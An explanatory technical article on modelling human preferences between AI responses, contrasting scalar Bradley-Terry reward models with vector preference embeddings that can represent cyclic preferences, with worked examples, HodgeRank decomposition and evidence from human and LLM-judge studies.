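# Preference embeddings: modelling cyclic human preferences between AI responses with vectors instead of a single reward

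## Pairwise preferences, scalar rewards and cycles

A preference embedding is a short list of numbers that a machine-learning model assigns to a piece of text. Combining the lists for two texts gives the probability that people prefer the first to the second. Researchers proposed preference embeddings as an alternative to the reward, the single number that developers of chat assistants usually use to grade a model's answers. Rewards rank all answers from worst to best, so they cannot represent a cycle. But human preferences can be cyclic, since a group of people may prefer answer A to answer B, B to C, and C to A. How often such cycles occur in real comparisons is an empirical question.

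### Comparisons and the reward model

A large language model takes a text called the prompt, such as a user's question, and produces a continuation called the response. It samples responses at random, so one prompt can yield many different responses, and developers want to make the better ones more likely. Nobody can write a formula for qualities such as tone or clarity, but most people can read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.

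Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such picks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the three-step recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train a base model, which only continues text, on examples of questions with good answers. They then collect comparisons between responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people chose. Finally, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model grades each one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make highly graded responses more likely.

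*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the objective of that last step as the expected reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probability distribution of the trained model's responses is from that of the model it started from. Developers need some restraint like this because the reward is only a proxy for what people want, and optimising a proxy too hard exploits its errors. Some also use a reward model without training the language model further, by sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward.

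A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number, the reward, written r(A) for response A. The reward also depends on the prompt, but the notation omits it because every comparison below is between responses to the same prompt.

### The Bradley-Terry model

People disagree with one another, and one person may choose differently on two days, so a reward model has to predict a probability. The preference probability P(i over j) is the chance that response i is preferred to response j for a given prompt. The preference score s(i over j) carries the same information on another scale, the log-odds:

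s(i over j) = log [ P(i over j) / (1 − P(i over j)) ]

The logistic function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns a score back into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50%, a score of 1 means 73%, and a score of 2 means 88%. Since P(j over i) is 1 − P(i over j), swapping the two responses only changes the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry.

So far nothing restricts the scores of different pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, adds the restriction that every score is a difference between two rewards:

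s(i over j) = r(i) − r(j), and therefore P(i over j) = σ(r(i) − r(j))

Only differences count. Adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction, so one reward can be set to zero by convention.

Training needs a measure of error. For a comparison in which people chose response c and rejected response d, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(c) − r(d))

The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all comparisons. Lambert describes models trained this way as the most common kind of reward model. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same assumption underlies direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

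Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the average loss this procedure minimises equals a constant plus a weighted average of the KL divergences between the true and predicted preference probabilities, where each pair's weight is how often the data compare it. Minimising the loss therefore recovers the true probabilities if some reward function can reproduce them. If none can, the result is a compromise in which pairs that appear more often count for more.

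Pukdee and colleagues also show that some synthetic datasets cannot contain cycles, whatever human readers of the same responses would have chosen. If a developer draws the "chosen" response from a good generator and, independently, the "rejected" one from a bad generator, no cycle can occur because a Bradley-Terry model fits the resulting preferences exactly. The model's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' probabilities for the response.

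### Why no scalar reward can produce a cycle

A cycle, or intransitive preference, exists when A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability above one half. The proof that a scalar reward excludes it takes three lines:

1. P(A over B) > 1/2 requires r(A) > r(B).
2. P(B over C) > 1/2 requires r(B) > r(C).
3. Hence r(A) > r(C), so P(C over A) < 1/2, and the loop cannot close.

The argument uses only the fact that the response with the higher reward has a better than even chance of being preferred, so replacing the logistic function with another increasing curve does not let the model represent cycles. A larger reward model or more data does not help either, because these improve the rewards but the model still compares responses by subtracting one reward from the other. Some reward models grade several qualities separately, such as helpfulness and safety. Huang, Li and colleagues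 (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, observe that these systems still combine the grades into one number for the final decision and so remain transitive. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes the related difficulty that annotators differ and one reward function cannot always summarise all their preferences.

Under Bradley-Terry, the scores for A over B, B over C and C over A are r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A), which sum to zero. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all three scores would have to be positive, so Bradley-Terry can't represent this cycle.

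### A running example and its Bradley-Terry fit

The running example is three responses to one prompt, with scores s(A over B) = 2, s(B over C) = 1 and s(C over A) = 0.3. The preference for A over B is strong, the preference for B over C is clear, and a slight majority prefers C to A, which completes the cycle. The scores sum to 3.3 rather than 0, so no set of rewards reproduces them.

Suppose a developer fits Bradley-Terry to many comparisons of these responses, with the same number for each pair. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that each response's predicted win probabilities against the other two must add up to the same total as its true win probabilities. Response A beats B 88% of the time and C 43%, so its total is 1.31. The totals for B and C are 0.85 and 0.84. With r(C) set to 0, the solution is r(A) = 0.64 and r(B) = 0.01.

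| Preference | True score | True probability | Bradley-Terry score | Bradley-Terry probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 65% |
| B over C | 1 | 73% | 0.01 | 50% |
| C over A | 0.3 | 57% | −0.64 | 35% |

The best Bradley-Terry fit misestimates all three preferences, not just the one that closes the cycle. It reverses the preference for C over A, reduces the clear preference for B over C to about 50%, and lowers the strong preference for A over B by more than 20 percentage points. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693 per comparison on these data, while predicting the true probabilities gives 0.543. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives 0.661, which is about a fifth of the possible improvement over always predicting 50%.

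The result of Pukdee and colleagues implies that the outcome changes when the data cover pairs unevenly. If the dataset compares A with B and B with C but never A with C, the rewards 3, 1 and 0 fit both observed pairs perfectly. But they give C a 5% chance of being preferred to A, when the true figure is 57%, and the training loss would not reveal the error.

A scalar model's accuracy on three-way cycles is also at most 67%, if the test contains each link equally often. A prediction counts as correct when the model gives the higher reward to the response that the majority prefers. Any strict ranking of three responses gets at most two links of the cycle right, because getting all three right would mean ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. The fit above reaches this limit, but it gives B only a very slightly higher reward than C.

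The ceiling applies to tests that score a model against the majority's choice. The gap is smaller when tests use individual votes, because votes are noisy and even a perfect model mispredicts many of them. In the running example, the ranking A, B, C agrees with 68% of single votes, while a model with the true probabilities agrees with 73%.

Zhang and colleagues found results in line with this limit. They built four datasets of three-way cycles from UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI-rated responses, and trained Bradley-Terry reward models on them. The models' accuracy was 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as random guessing, which fits the third figure. The other three are within about five points of 67%, the most a ranking could achieve on balanced three-way cycles.

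### Preferences that are transitive but not additive

Bradley-Terry can also fail when there is no cycle, because it requires preferences to be additive as well as transitive. Preferences are transitive if, whenever A is preferred to B and B to C, A is also preferred to C. They are additive if their scores satisfy s(A over B) + s(B over C) = s(A over C). Additive preferences are always transitive, but the reverse does not hold.

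The Elo score, which chess federations use to rate players, predicts results from score differences in the same way as Bradley-Terry. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) constructed a family of three-player games in which the first player beats both others by a small margin and the second beats the third by a large one. Over a wide range of such margins, the fitted Elo score ranks the second player above the first, although the first wins more than half of their matches.

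The same thing can happen with responses. Let D, E and F be three responses to another prompt, where people prefer D to E 55% of the time, D to F 55% of the time, and E to F 95% of the time. These preferences are consistent with the order D, E, F. The scores are 0.20 for D over E and 2.94 for E over F. If scores were additive, the score for D over F would be 3.14, which corresponds to a preference of 96%, but it is only 0.20.

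When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by the sum of their win probabilities against the others. The sums are 1.10 for D, 1.40 for E and 0.50 for F, so E ranks first. The fitted rewards are about 0.89 for D, 1.33 for E and 0 for F, so the model predicts that D beats E only 39% of the time, when the actual rate is 55%. E beats F 95% of the time in this example, but any rate above 65% would rank E first as long as D beats both others 55% of the time.

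The two failures call for different remedies. In the running example, no assignment of rewards gets all three directions right. For D, E and F, the rewards 2, 1 and 0 get the directions right but the probabilities wrong. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss gives different rewards, because a large error on a lopsided pair adds more to the loss than a small error on a close one. A poor Bradley-Terry fit, or even a reversed prediction, therefore does not show that people's preferences cycle. To establish that, a developer has to check the direction of preference in every pair.

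### What an embedding changes

The embedding approach keeps the logistic function and the training on comparisons, but replaces the difference between two rewards with a product of two vectors. Each response gets a vector of 2k numbers, its preference embedding, and the product of two embeddings, which changes sign when they are swapped, is the preference score. The scores around a loop of three responses no longer have to sum to zero, so the model can represent both cycles and transitive preferences that are not additive. Zhang and colleagues call their version for language model responses the General Preference Model (GPM). Like a scalar reward model, it processes each response once, whereas a pair classifier, which reads two responses together and outputs the preferred one, needs a separate run for every pair. Bradley-Terry is a special case of GPM in which each response has two numbers,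 one of them the same non-zero constant for all responses. The score is then a difference between rewards, up to a constant factor.

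## Checking whether the data contain cycles

Before choosing a model that can represent cycles, a developer needs to know whether the comparisons contain any. Random errors produce loops in the votes too, so counting loops is not enough. Many preference datasets also lack one of the three comparisons needed to form a loop.

### Where cycles come from

One person can have cyclic preferences if they weigh several criteria. Suppose a rater judges answers on accuracy, tone and brevity, and prefers the answer that is better on at least two of the three. If three answers rank A > B > C on accuracy, B > C > A on tone and C > A > B on brevity, the rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, despite applying the same rule every time and making no mistakes. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, point out that anyone who ranks by multiple criteria can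 face this problem, so a cycle in the data is not necessarily an error.

A cycle can also arise when a rater's criterion changes between comparisons. Suppose response B is longer and slightly more accurate than A, and C is longer and slightly more accurate than B. A rater who overlooks small differences in accuracy picks the shorter response in each of these pairs, so A beats B and B beats C. But the difference in accuracy between A and C is large enough to notice, so the rater picks C over A.

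Pooling the votes of several people can produce a cycle even if each of them has a strict ranking. The smallest case needs three raters:

| Rater's ranking | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A, 2 to 1 | B, 2 to 1 | C, 2 to 1 |

This is the Condorcet paradox. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet later formalised it. In the pooled data, each link of the cycle has a probability of 67% and a score of 0.69. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same probabilities as an example of votes that no scalar reward can fit.

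### How often noise alone produces a cycle

If raters choose at random, the three comparisons among A, B and C have eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are cycles (one in each direction). With one vote per pair, 25% of triples will therefore look cyclic even though the raters have no preferences.

The rate is not much lower when people have a clear order. Suppose the order is A, B, C, and each vote agrees with it 70% of the time. The votes form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A if the first two agree with the order and the third does not. This has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 14.7%. The opposite cycle has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 6.3%, which brings the total to 21%. For any agreement rate p, the total is p(1 − p), so even at 90% agreement, 9% of triples look cyclic.

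Repeated votes reduce the problem if the developer takes the majority on each pair:

| Votes per pair | Majority agrees with the order on a pair | Triples that falsely look cyclic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 21% |
| 5 | 84% | 14% |
| 11 | 92% | 7% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% |

They don't help when people are indifferent. If people are equally likely to prefer either response in every pair, the majorities form a cycle 25% of the time for any odd number of votes. To exclude near-ties, Dong and colleagues require each link in a cycle to have a probability of at least one half plus a margin δ. The three rotated rankings form a cycle at any margin up to 17 percentage points, and the running example does at any margin up to 7.

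### What data a test needs

Testing for a cycle requires votes on all three pairs in a triple of responses. Many datasets have only one pair of responses per prompt. Such a dataset cannot show a cycle, however many prompts it covers, because comparisons under different prompts involve different responses. Four responses per prompt give six pairs and four triples, and ten responses give 45 pairs and 120 triples.

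If raters have compared every pair and there are no ties, checking triples is enough, because any longer cycle then contains a cycle of three. Checking triples is not enough when some pairs are missing. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six alternatives in which every triple with all three comparisons is consistent, yet the comparisons form a cycle through all six.

Whether cycles can appear also depends on how the comparisons were obtained. Some datasets hold a rating or a rank for each item, and researchers derive the comparisons from these. Dong and colleagues, for instance, built pairwise preferences from Jester, a collection of individual ratings of jokes, and from Sushi, in which people ranked types of sushi. One person's ratings or ranking always put the items in order, so no individual cycle can appear in such data, even if that person would have chosen cyclically between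 pairs. Cycles can appear only when several people's preferences are pooled.

The number of votes needed depends mainly on the weakest link in the cycle, which in the running example is the 57% preference for C over A. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of showing that a link is above 50%, with a 5% risk of a false positive. The usual normal approximation gives about 280 votes for C against A, about 27 for B against C and about 10 for A against B. With fewer votes on the weakest link, the majority may still favour C, but the developer can't rule out that A beats C and the triple is transitive.

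Searching many triples for cycles requires a stricter threshold, because with a 5% risk of a false positive per test, 1,000 transitive triples can produce up to 50 false cycles on average. One remedy is to find candidate triples in half of the votes and test them on the other half.

### Splitting scores into a ranking part and a cyclic part

A yes-or-no test ignores how large a cycle is. Jiang and colleagues developed a method, now known as HodgeRank, that divides a set of preference scores into the part that rewards can explain and the part that they cannot. The method finds the rewards that minimise

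sum over pairs of w(i, j) × [ s(i over j) − (r(i) − r(j)) ]²

where the weight w(i, j) is the number of votes on the pair. The reward differences are the ranking part, and whatever remains is the cyclic part. This is ordinary least-squares regression, so it is cheap even for large datasets. By contrast, finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes is computationally intractable in general.

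When every pair has the same weight, each response's reward is the average of its scores against all responses, counting a score of 0 against itself. For the running example this gives

r(A) = (2 − 0.3 + 0) / 3 = 0.57

r(B) = (−2 + 1 + 0) / 3 = −0.33

r(C) = (−1 + 0.3 + 0) / 3 = −0.23

The reward differences are 0.9 for A over B, −0.1 for B over C and −0.8 for C over A. Subtracting them from the scores 2, 1 and 0.3 leaves 1.1 on every link. With three responses, the cyclic part is always the same on each link and equals a third of the sum of the scores around the loop, which is 3.3 here. Jiang and colleagues call this sum the curl, after the quantity in vector calculus that measures rotation.

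The ranking and cyclic parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the sum of the squared scores. That total is 5.09, of which the ranking part accounts for 1.46 and the cyclic part for 3.63, or 71%. HodgeRank puts C just ahead of B, while the Bradley-Terry fit put B just ahead of C, because HodgeRank minimises squared errors in the scores and Bradley-Terry training minimises a loss on the probabilities.

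A large cyclic part does not prove that a cycle exists. The responses D, E and F from the previous section have the transitive order D, E, F, but their scores are not additive:

| Preference | Score | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| B over C | 1 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| C over A | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| D over E | 0.20 | −0.78 | 0.98 |
| E over F | 2.94 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
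| F over D | −0.20 | −1.18 | 0.98 |

The cyclic part accounts for 33% of the squared score for D, E and F, even though they don't form a cycle. A cycle exists only if the cyclic part is large enough to make all three scores positive. In the running example, the cyclic part is 1.1, which is enough to offset a reward difference of −0.8. For F over D, it is 0.98, which is too small to offset a difference of −1.18. The cyclic share therefore measures how badly a scalar reward fits and doesn't show whether people's preferences cycle.

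It takes far fewer votes to detect that a scalar model doesn't fit than to detect a cycle. With 20 votes on each pair of the running example, the standard error of the sum around the loop is roughly 1. The true sum is 3.3, more than three standard errors from zero, so this many votes will usually show that the scores are not additive. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on a scalar reward's excess loss that grows with the square of this sum. The bound applies to rewards whose predictions are no more lopsided than the true probabilities.

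Small samples are a problem because the log-odds are infinite when all votes on a pair agree. Jiang and colleagues list other measures that stay finite, such as the share of votes for i minus the share for j. With one vote per pair, this difference is 1 or −1, and the sum around a triple is ±3 if the votes form a cycle and ±1 otherwise. The procedure then amounts to counting the "circular triads" that Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced in 1940. Another solution is to fit the scores directly to the votes by minimising a loss, as Bertrand and colleagues do for games.

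When there are many responses, it also helps to know which ones the cycles involve. Jiang and colleagues describe food lovers who cannot agree on an order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The cycles here involve only closely ranked items, so the ranking between the two groups is reliable. In such data, a scalar reward could still separate good responses from bad ones, but it could not order the good ones. The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) is a trained model with the same split between a ranking part and a cyclic part.

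### Evidence from individuals

The classic experiment on individual people is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), which used five gambles. From the first gamble to the last, the chance of winning rose in equal steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell in equal steps from $5.00 to $4.00. A shaded sector of a disc showed the chance, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. After a preliminary session with 18 students, Tversky selected eight who seemed prone to cyclic choices and had them choose between each pair 20 times. Most of the eight tended to choose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were far apart, so their preferences formed a cycle. The experiment shows that a changing criterion can produce cycles, but it does not show how common cycles are, because Tversky selected the participants and designed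 the gambles to produce them.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober disputed even the narrower conclusion in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They argued that a person may have a strict order at every moment, but that the order can change. If someone alternates among the orders A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, their majority choices form a cycle for the same reason the three raters' choices did above.

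To rule out such alternation, the data must meet a stricter condition: the probabilities of the three links in a cycle must add up to more than 2. Any strict order agrees with at most two of the links, so no mixture of orders can exceed that total. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this kind of condition to Tversky's data and to data from more than 20 other studies of intransitive choice, and found that many of these data sets were consistent with transitive preferences that vary over time. The evidence that individuals have stable cyclic preferences is weaker than the fame of Tversky's experiment suggests.

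The dispute matters less to someone who only wants to predict votes. A person who alternates between rankings and a person with a fixed cycle can produce the same cyclic majority preferences, which no scalar reward can represent.

### Evidence from pooled preferences

The main recent result on pooled preferences is a theorem by Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They assume that each labeler has a strict ranking of n responses, drawn at random from a distribution that may favour some rankings over others. They prove that, with three or more labelers, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast as n grows, and conclude that reward-based methods cannot fully capture human preferences.

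The theorem is about whether there is a cycle anywhere among many responses, which can be nearly certain even when only a small minority of triples are cyclic. Suppose three labelers each pick one of the six rankings of three responses at random. Of the 216 possible combinations, 12 give a majority cycle, or 5.6%. With a very large number of labelers, the figure is 8.8%. Twenty responses contain 1,140 triples, so at a rate of 5.6% the expected number of cyclic triples is about 63, though 94% of triples are transitive. Real labelers also agree more than random rankings do, which makes cycles rarer. For a fixed set of responses with a clear majority order, adding labelers from the same population makes false cycles disappear.

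Liu and colleagues also state that a reward model can represent preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. This is true for which response in each pair the majority prefers, but not for the probabilities under Bradley-Terry, as D, E and F show.

Dong and colleagues examined three real datasets, Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench (human judgements of chat dialogues). They used a pretrained sentence encoder to group similar items and fitted one reward per group. As the encoder distinguished more items, the rewards lost less information about them, but a second part of the loss, which they call the agreement cost, increased. It measures how far the preferences among groups are from the closest Bradley-Terry fit. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A coarse reward model can therefore hide inconsistent preferences by treating different responses as the same.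 But the agreement cost is positive for any preferences that are not additive, so its increase does not show how many triples are cyclic.

Game results offer more data per pair than most collections of responses. Bertrand and colleagues also analysed more than 4.7 million chess games between strong players on Lichess and more than 1.7 million games of the strategy game StarCraft II. They fitted a model with two numbers per player, which can represent either an order or a cycle. When they kept only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times, the chess players fell into a fully transitive order. StarCraft looked less transitive than chess even with more than 200 games per pair, which fits its reputation among players, though Bertrand and colleagues still classify both games as transitive.

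They also hid 20% of the pairs in results from a range of other games and predicted them. On average, their model predicted the hidden results better than Elo. Its advantage was larger for games that experts consider cyclic, such as simplified poker and Blotto, in which players divide troops between battlefields. In their article's title, they describe real-world games as transitive but not additive. If preferences between responses behave like chess results, a vector model could improve the predicted probabilities even if the preferences contain no cycles.

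The datasets of cycles that Zhang and colleagues used to test GPM were artificial, so they do not help estimate how often cycles occur in real human preferences. Counting cycles directly would require many human votes on every pair of several responses to the same prompt, and such data are expensive.

### Evidence from language models as judges

Developers often replace human raters with a language model that reads two responses and picks one. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two such judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on the instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models. For each of four sets of three chat models, both judges compared the models' responses to every instruction in pairs. Because judges often favour a response for its position in the prompt, the researchers presented each pair in both orders, ran each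 order twice, and averaged the results.

GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rates were between 20.9% and 22.9% in all four sets, close to the 25% that random choice would produce. According to the noise calculation, a judge with a strict order who errs independently in 4% to 9% of comparisons would produce GPT-4-Turbo's rates.

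Position bias explains some of the non-transitive preferences. Swapping the order of the responses changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences for more than 96% of instructions. Averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% compared with assigning positions at random. Some cases remained even among instructions where swapping changed none of its preferences, so position bias was not the only cause. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs when the responses are similar in quality.

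Changing the prompt helped little. Giving the judge a checklist reduced non-transitivity slightly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased non-transitivity. *ELSPR* (2025) also describes the gains from prompt templates as limited, and proposes removing non-transitive judgements from the data used to train judges. If a developer removes these judgements before testing for cycles, the test will understate how often the judge produced cycles.

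The cycles mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions, and they found none in the overall win rates of 20 chat models. The win rates still deviated from additivity. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Bradley-Terry would therefore predict that GPT-4-Turbo also wins 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Cycles can occur on individual prompts even when a leaderboard has none, and a reward model has to deal with individual prompts.

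Newer judges may behave differently from GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Chawla and colleagues studied seven more recent open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B, on four tasks with 50 items each. The models compared jokes by how funny they were, US cities by population, and isotopes by half-life, and chose which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. Each model repeatedly compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, with four wordings of the question and the items in both orders.

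Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single ranking with noise could explain the choices. If each item has a fixed value and the noise is independent and identically distributed, then whenever people or models prefer i to j and j to k, their preference for i over k must be at least as strong as the stronger of the other two. The researchers measured how far the choices fell short of this condition on average and compared the result with data simulated from a single noisy ranking. They rejected the single ranking in nearly all combinations of model and task. When they repeated the analysis with the wording and presentation order held fixed, the violations remained statistically significant in every combination.

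This condition is stricter than transitivity, and D, E and F violate it without forming a cycle, so rejecting a single noisy order does not show that cycles are common. The researchers did find individual cycles. In one, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each language model mixes several consistent orders, as a population of voters does. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, which draws one order for each choice and then compares the two items by that order's rewards. In the sacrifice task, the effective number of orders ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for human votes on the same dilemmas. The mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single order.

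Two of their results count against reading the orders as competing values. OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.9 orders on city populations, where only one order is correct, so inconsistent errors can look like several orders. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had just one order, which cannot produce the violations that led the researchers to reject a single order. The items were also not responses to prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how often a judge's preferences between responses would cycle.

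### Why pooled votes do not reveal the source

Suppose a developer has thousands of votes on A, B and C, and each link of the cycle has a probability of 67%. At least three different populations of raters could have produced these votes:

| Population | Each link in the pooled votes | Raters whose own three votes form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A third of raters hold each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B | 67% | 0% |
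| All raters are alike, and each votes for every link with a probability of two thirds, independently | 67% | 33% |
| Two thirds of raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the rest have all three opposite preferences | 67% | 100% |

If each rater judges only one pair, the three populations generate the same data. More votes make the 67% more precise but don't help tell the populations apart, and neither does training a model on the pooled votes. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, attribute intransitive collective preferences to differences between people whose own preferences are transitive. That is plausible for a diverse group of raters, but pooled votes alone cannot confirm it.

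Pairwise comparisons can hide differences between raters even when there are no cycles. If half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, cites a general result by Qin and colleagues that when raters differ, pairwise comparisons cannot identify the distribution of their preferences, and researchers need rankings of at least three responses.

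Pooled votes can sometimes rule out the possibility that every rater has a strict ranking. In any mixture of strict rankings, the probabilities of the three links in a cycle add up to at most 2. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this limit to individuals, but it also holds for groups. The rotated rankings reach exactly 2. In the running example the sum is 0.88 + 0.73 + 0.57, or about 2.19, so strict rankings alone cannot have produced it. If every rater answers each pair consistently, at least 19% of them must each hold the full cyclic preference. Bradley-Terry noise within each rater does not raise the limit, but errors that are much more frequent on some pairs than on others can.

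To find out whether a cycle exists within individual raters or only between them, the developer has to record who cast each vote and have the same raters judge all three pairs. Each rater should judge the pairs several times, in both presentation orders, to separate stable preferences from noise. The developer still cannot tell from the votes whether a rater weighs several criteria together or switches between them, since both kinds of rater would cast the same votes. That would require separate ratings on each criterion or the raters' stated reasons.

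## How an embedding scores a pair of responses

The scores around the loop of the running example add up to 3.3, so no set of rewards can reproduce them, but a preference embedding can with two numbers per response. You can do the calculation by hand, and its geometry shows which preferences a set of vectors can represent.

### One block as a signed area

In the smallest case, k = 1, the embeddings of two responses are vectors in the plane, a = (a1, a2) and b = (b1, b2). The score is

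s(a over b) = a1·b2 − a2·b1

Its size is the area of the parallelogram that has the two vectors as sides. Its sign is positive if the shorter turn from a to b is anticlockwise, and negative if it is clockwise. In terms of lengths and directions, the same quantity is

s(a over b) = |a| × |b| × sin(angle from a to b)

where anticlockwise angles count as positive. A response is therefore preferred to every response that lies less than 180° anticlockwise from it. For given lengths, the preference is strongest at 90° and fades to a tie at 180°.

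Swapping the responses gives b1·a2 − b2·a1, which is the same two products with their signs reversed. This makes the score skew-symmetric for any vectors, so the model does not have to learn this property from data. Comparing a response with itself gives a1·a2 − a2·a1 = 0, which corresponds to a preference probability of 50%. Two different responses also tie if their vectors point in the same or opposite directions.

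The dot product, a1·b1 + a2·b2, cannot replace this formula. It stays the same when the vectors swap places, so it measures similarity and cannot show which response is preferred. Giving each response several numbers is not enough either. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out that multiplying each player's vector by one shared weight vector and subtracting the results gives the ordinary Elo rating, because each product is a single number. To represent a cycle, the model has to multiply the two players' vectors with each other.

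### A cycle of three equal preferences

Three vectors of length 1, spaced 120° apart, give the simplest cycle. Call them X = (1, 0), Y = (−0.5, 0.87) and Z = (−0.5, −0.87). Their scores are

s(X over Y) = 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87

s(Y over Z) = (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87

s(Z over X) = (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

A score of 0.87 corresponds to a probability of 70%, so people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each 70% of the time. Multiplying every vector by a number c multiplies every score by c², so vectors of length 1.52 in the same directions would raise the three scores to 2 and the probabilities to 88%.

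*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) uses this arrangement to represent rock-paper-scissors. It calls the one-block score the disc game because the players are points in a disc. The paper's example gives the vectors a length of √3ε/2 and the scores as ε², but this length yields scores of 0.65ε². Scores of ε² need a length of about 1.07ε.

Longer cycles work the same way. With four unit vectors 90° apart, each response is preferred to the next with a score of 1, while opposite responses tie. With five vectors 72° apart, each response is preferred to the next with a score of 0.95 and to the one after that with 0.59. In a single block, the angles that produce the cycle therefore also determine the scores between non-adjacent responses.

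### Embedding the running example

The three preferences in the running example have different strengths, so the vectors need different lengths or unequal spacing. Choosing A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 2) makes s(A over B) equal to 2. Each of the other two scores then determines one coordinate of C. Since s(C over A) is minus C's second coordinate, that coordinate must be −0.3. Since s(B over C) is −2 times C's first coordinate, that one must be −0.5. The embedding is

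A = (1, 0), B = (0, 2), C = (−0.5, −0.3)

| Preference | First product, a1·b2 | Second product, a2·b1 | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 2 | 88% |
| B over C | 0 × (−0.3) = 0 | 2 × (−0.5) = −1 | 1 | 73% |
| C over A | (−0.5) × 0 = 0 | (−0.3) × 1 = −0.3 | 0.3 | 57% |

All three scores are exact, so the loss per comparison falls to 0.543, the lowest possible value, compared with 0.661 for the best Bradley-Terry fit. The same procedure can fit any three scores exactly, cyclic or not, so an exact fit to three responses doesn't show how well a model will predict preferences between new ones.

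Different sets of vectors can produce the same scores. Doubling every first coordinate and halving every second one gives A = (2, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −0.15), and the three scores stay the same. Rotating all the vectors by the same angle also leaves the scores unchanged. A single coordinate therefore has no meaning of its own, so a developer can't read the first number of an embedding as, say, helpfulness.

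### Bradley-Terry as points on a line

Bradley-Terry appears when every embedding consists of the reward and the same non-zero constant c:

v(i) = (r(i), c)

s(i over j) = r(i)·c − c·r(j) = c × (r(i) − r(j))

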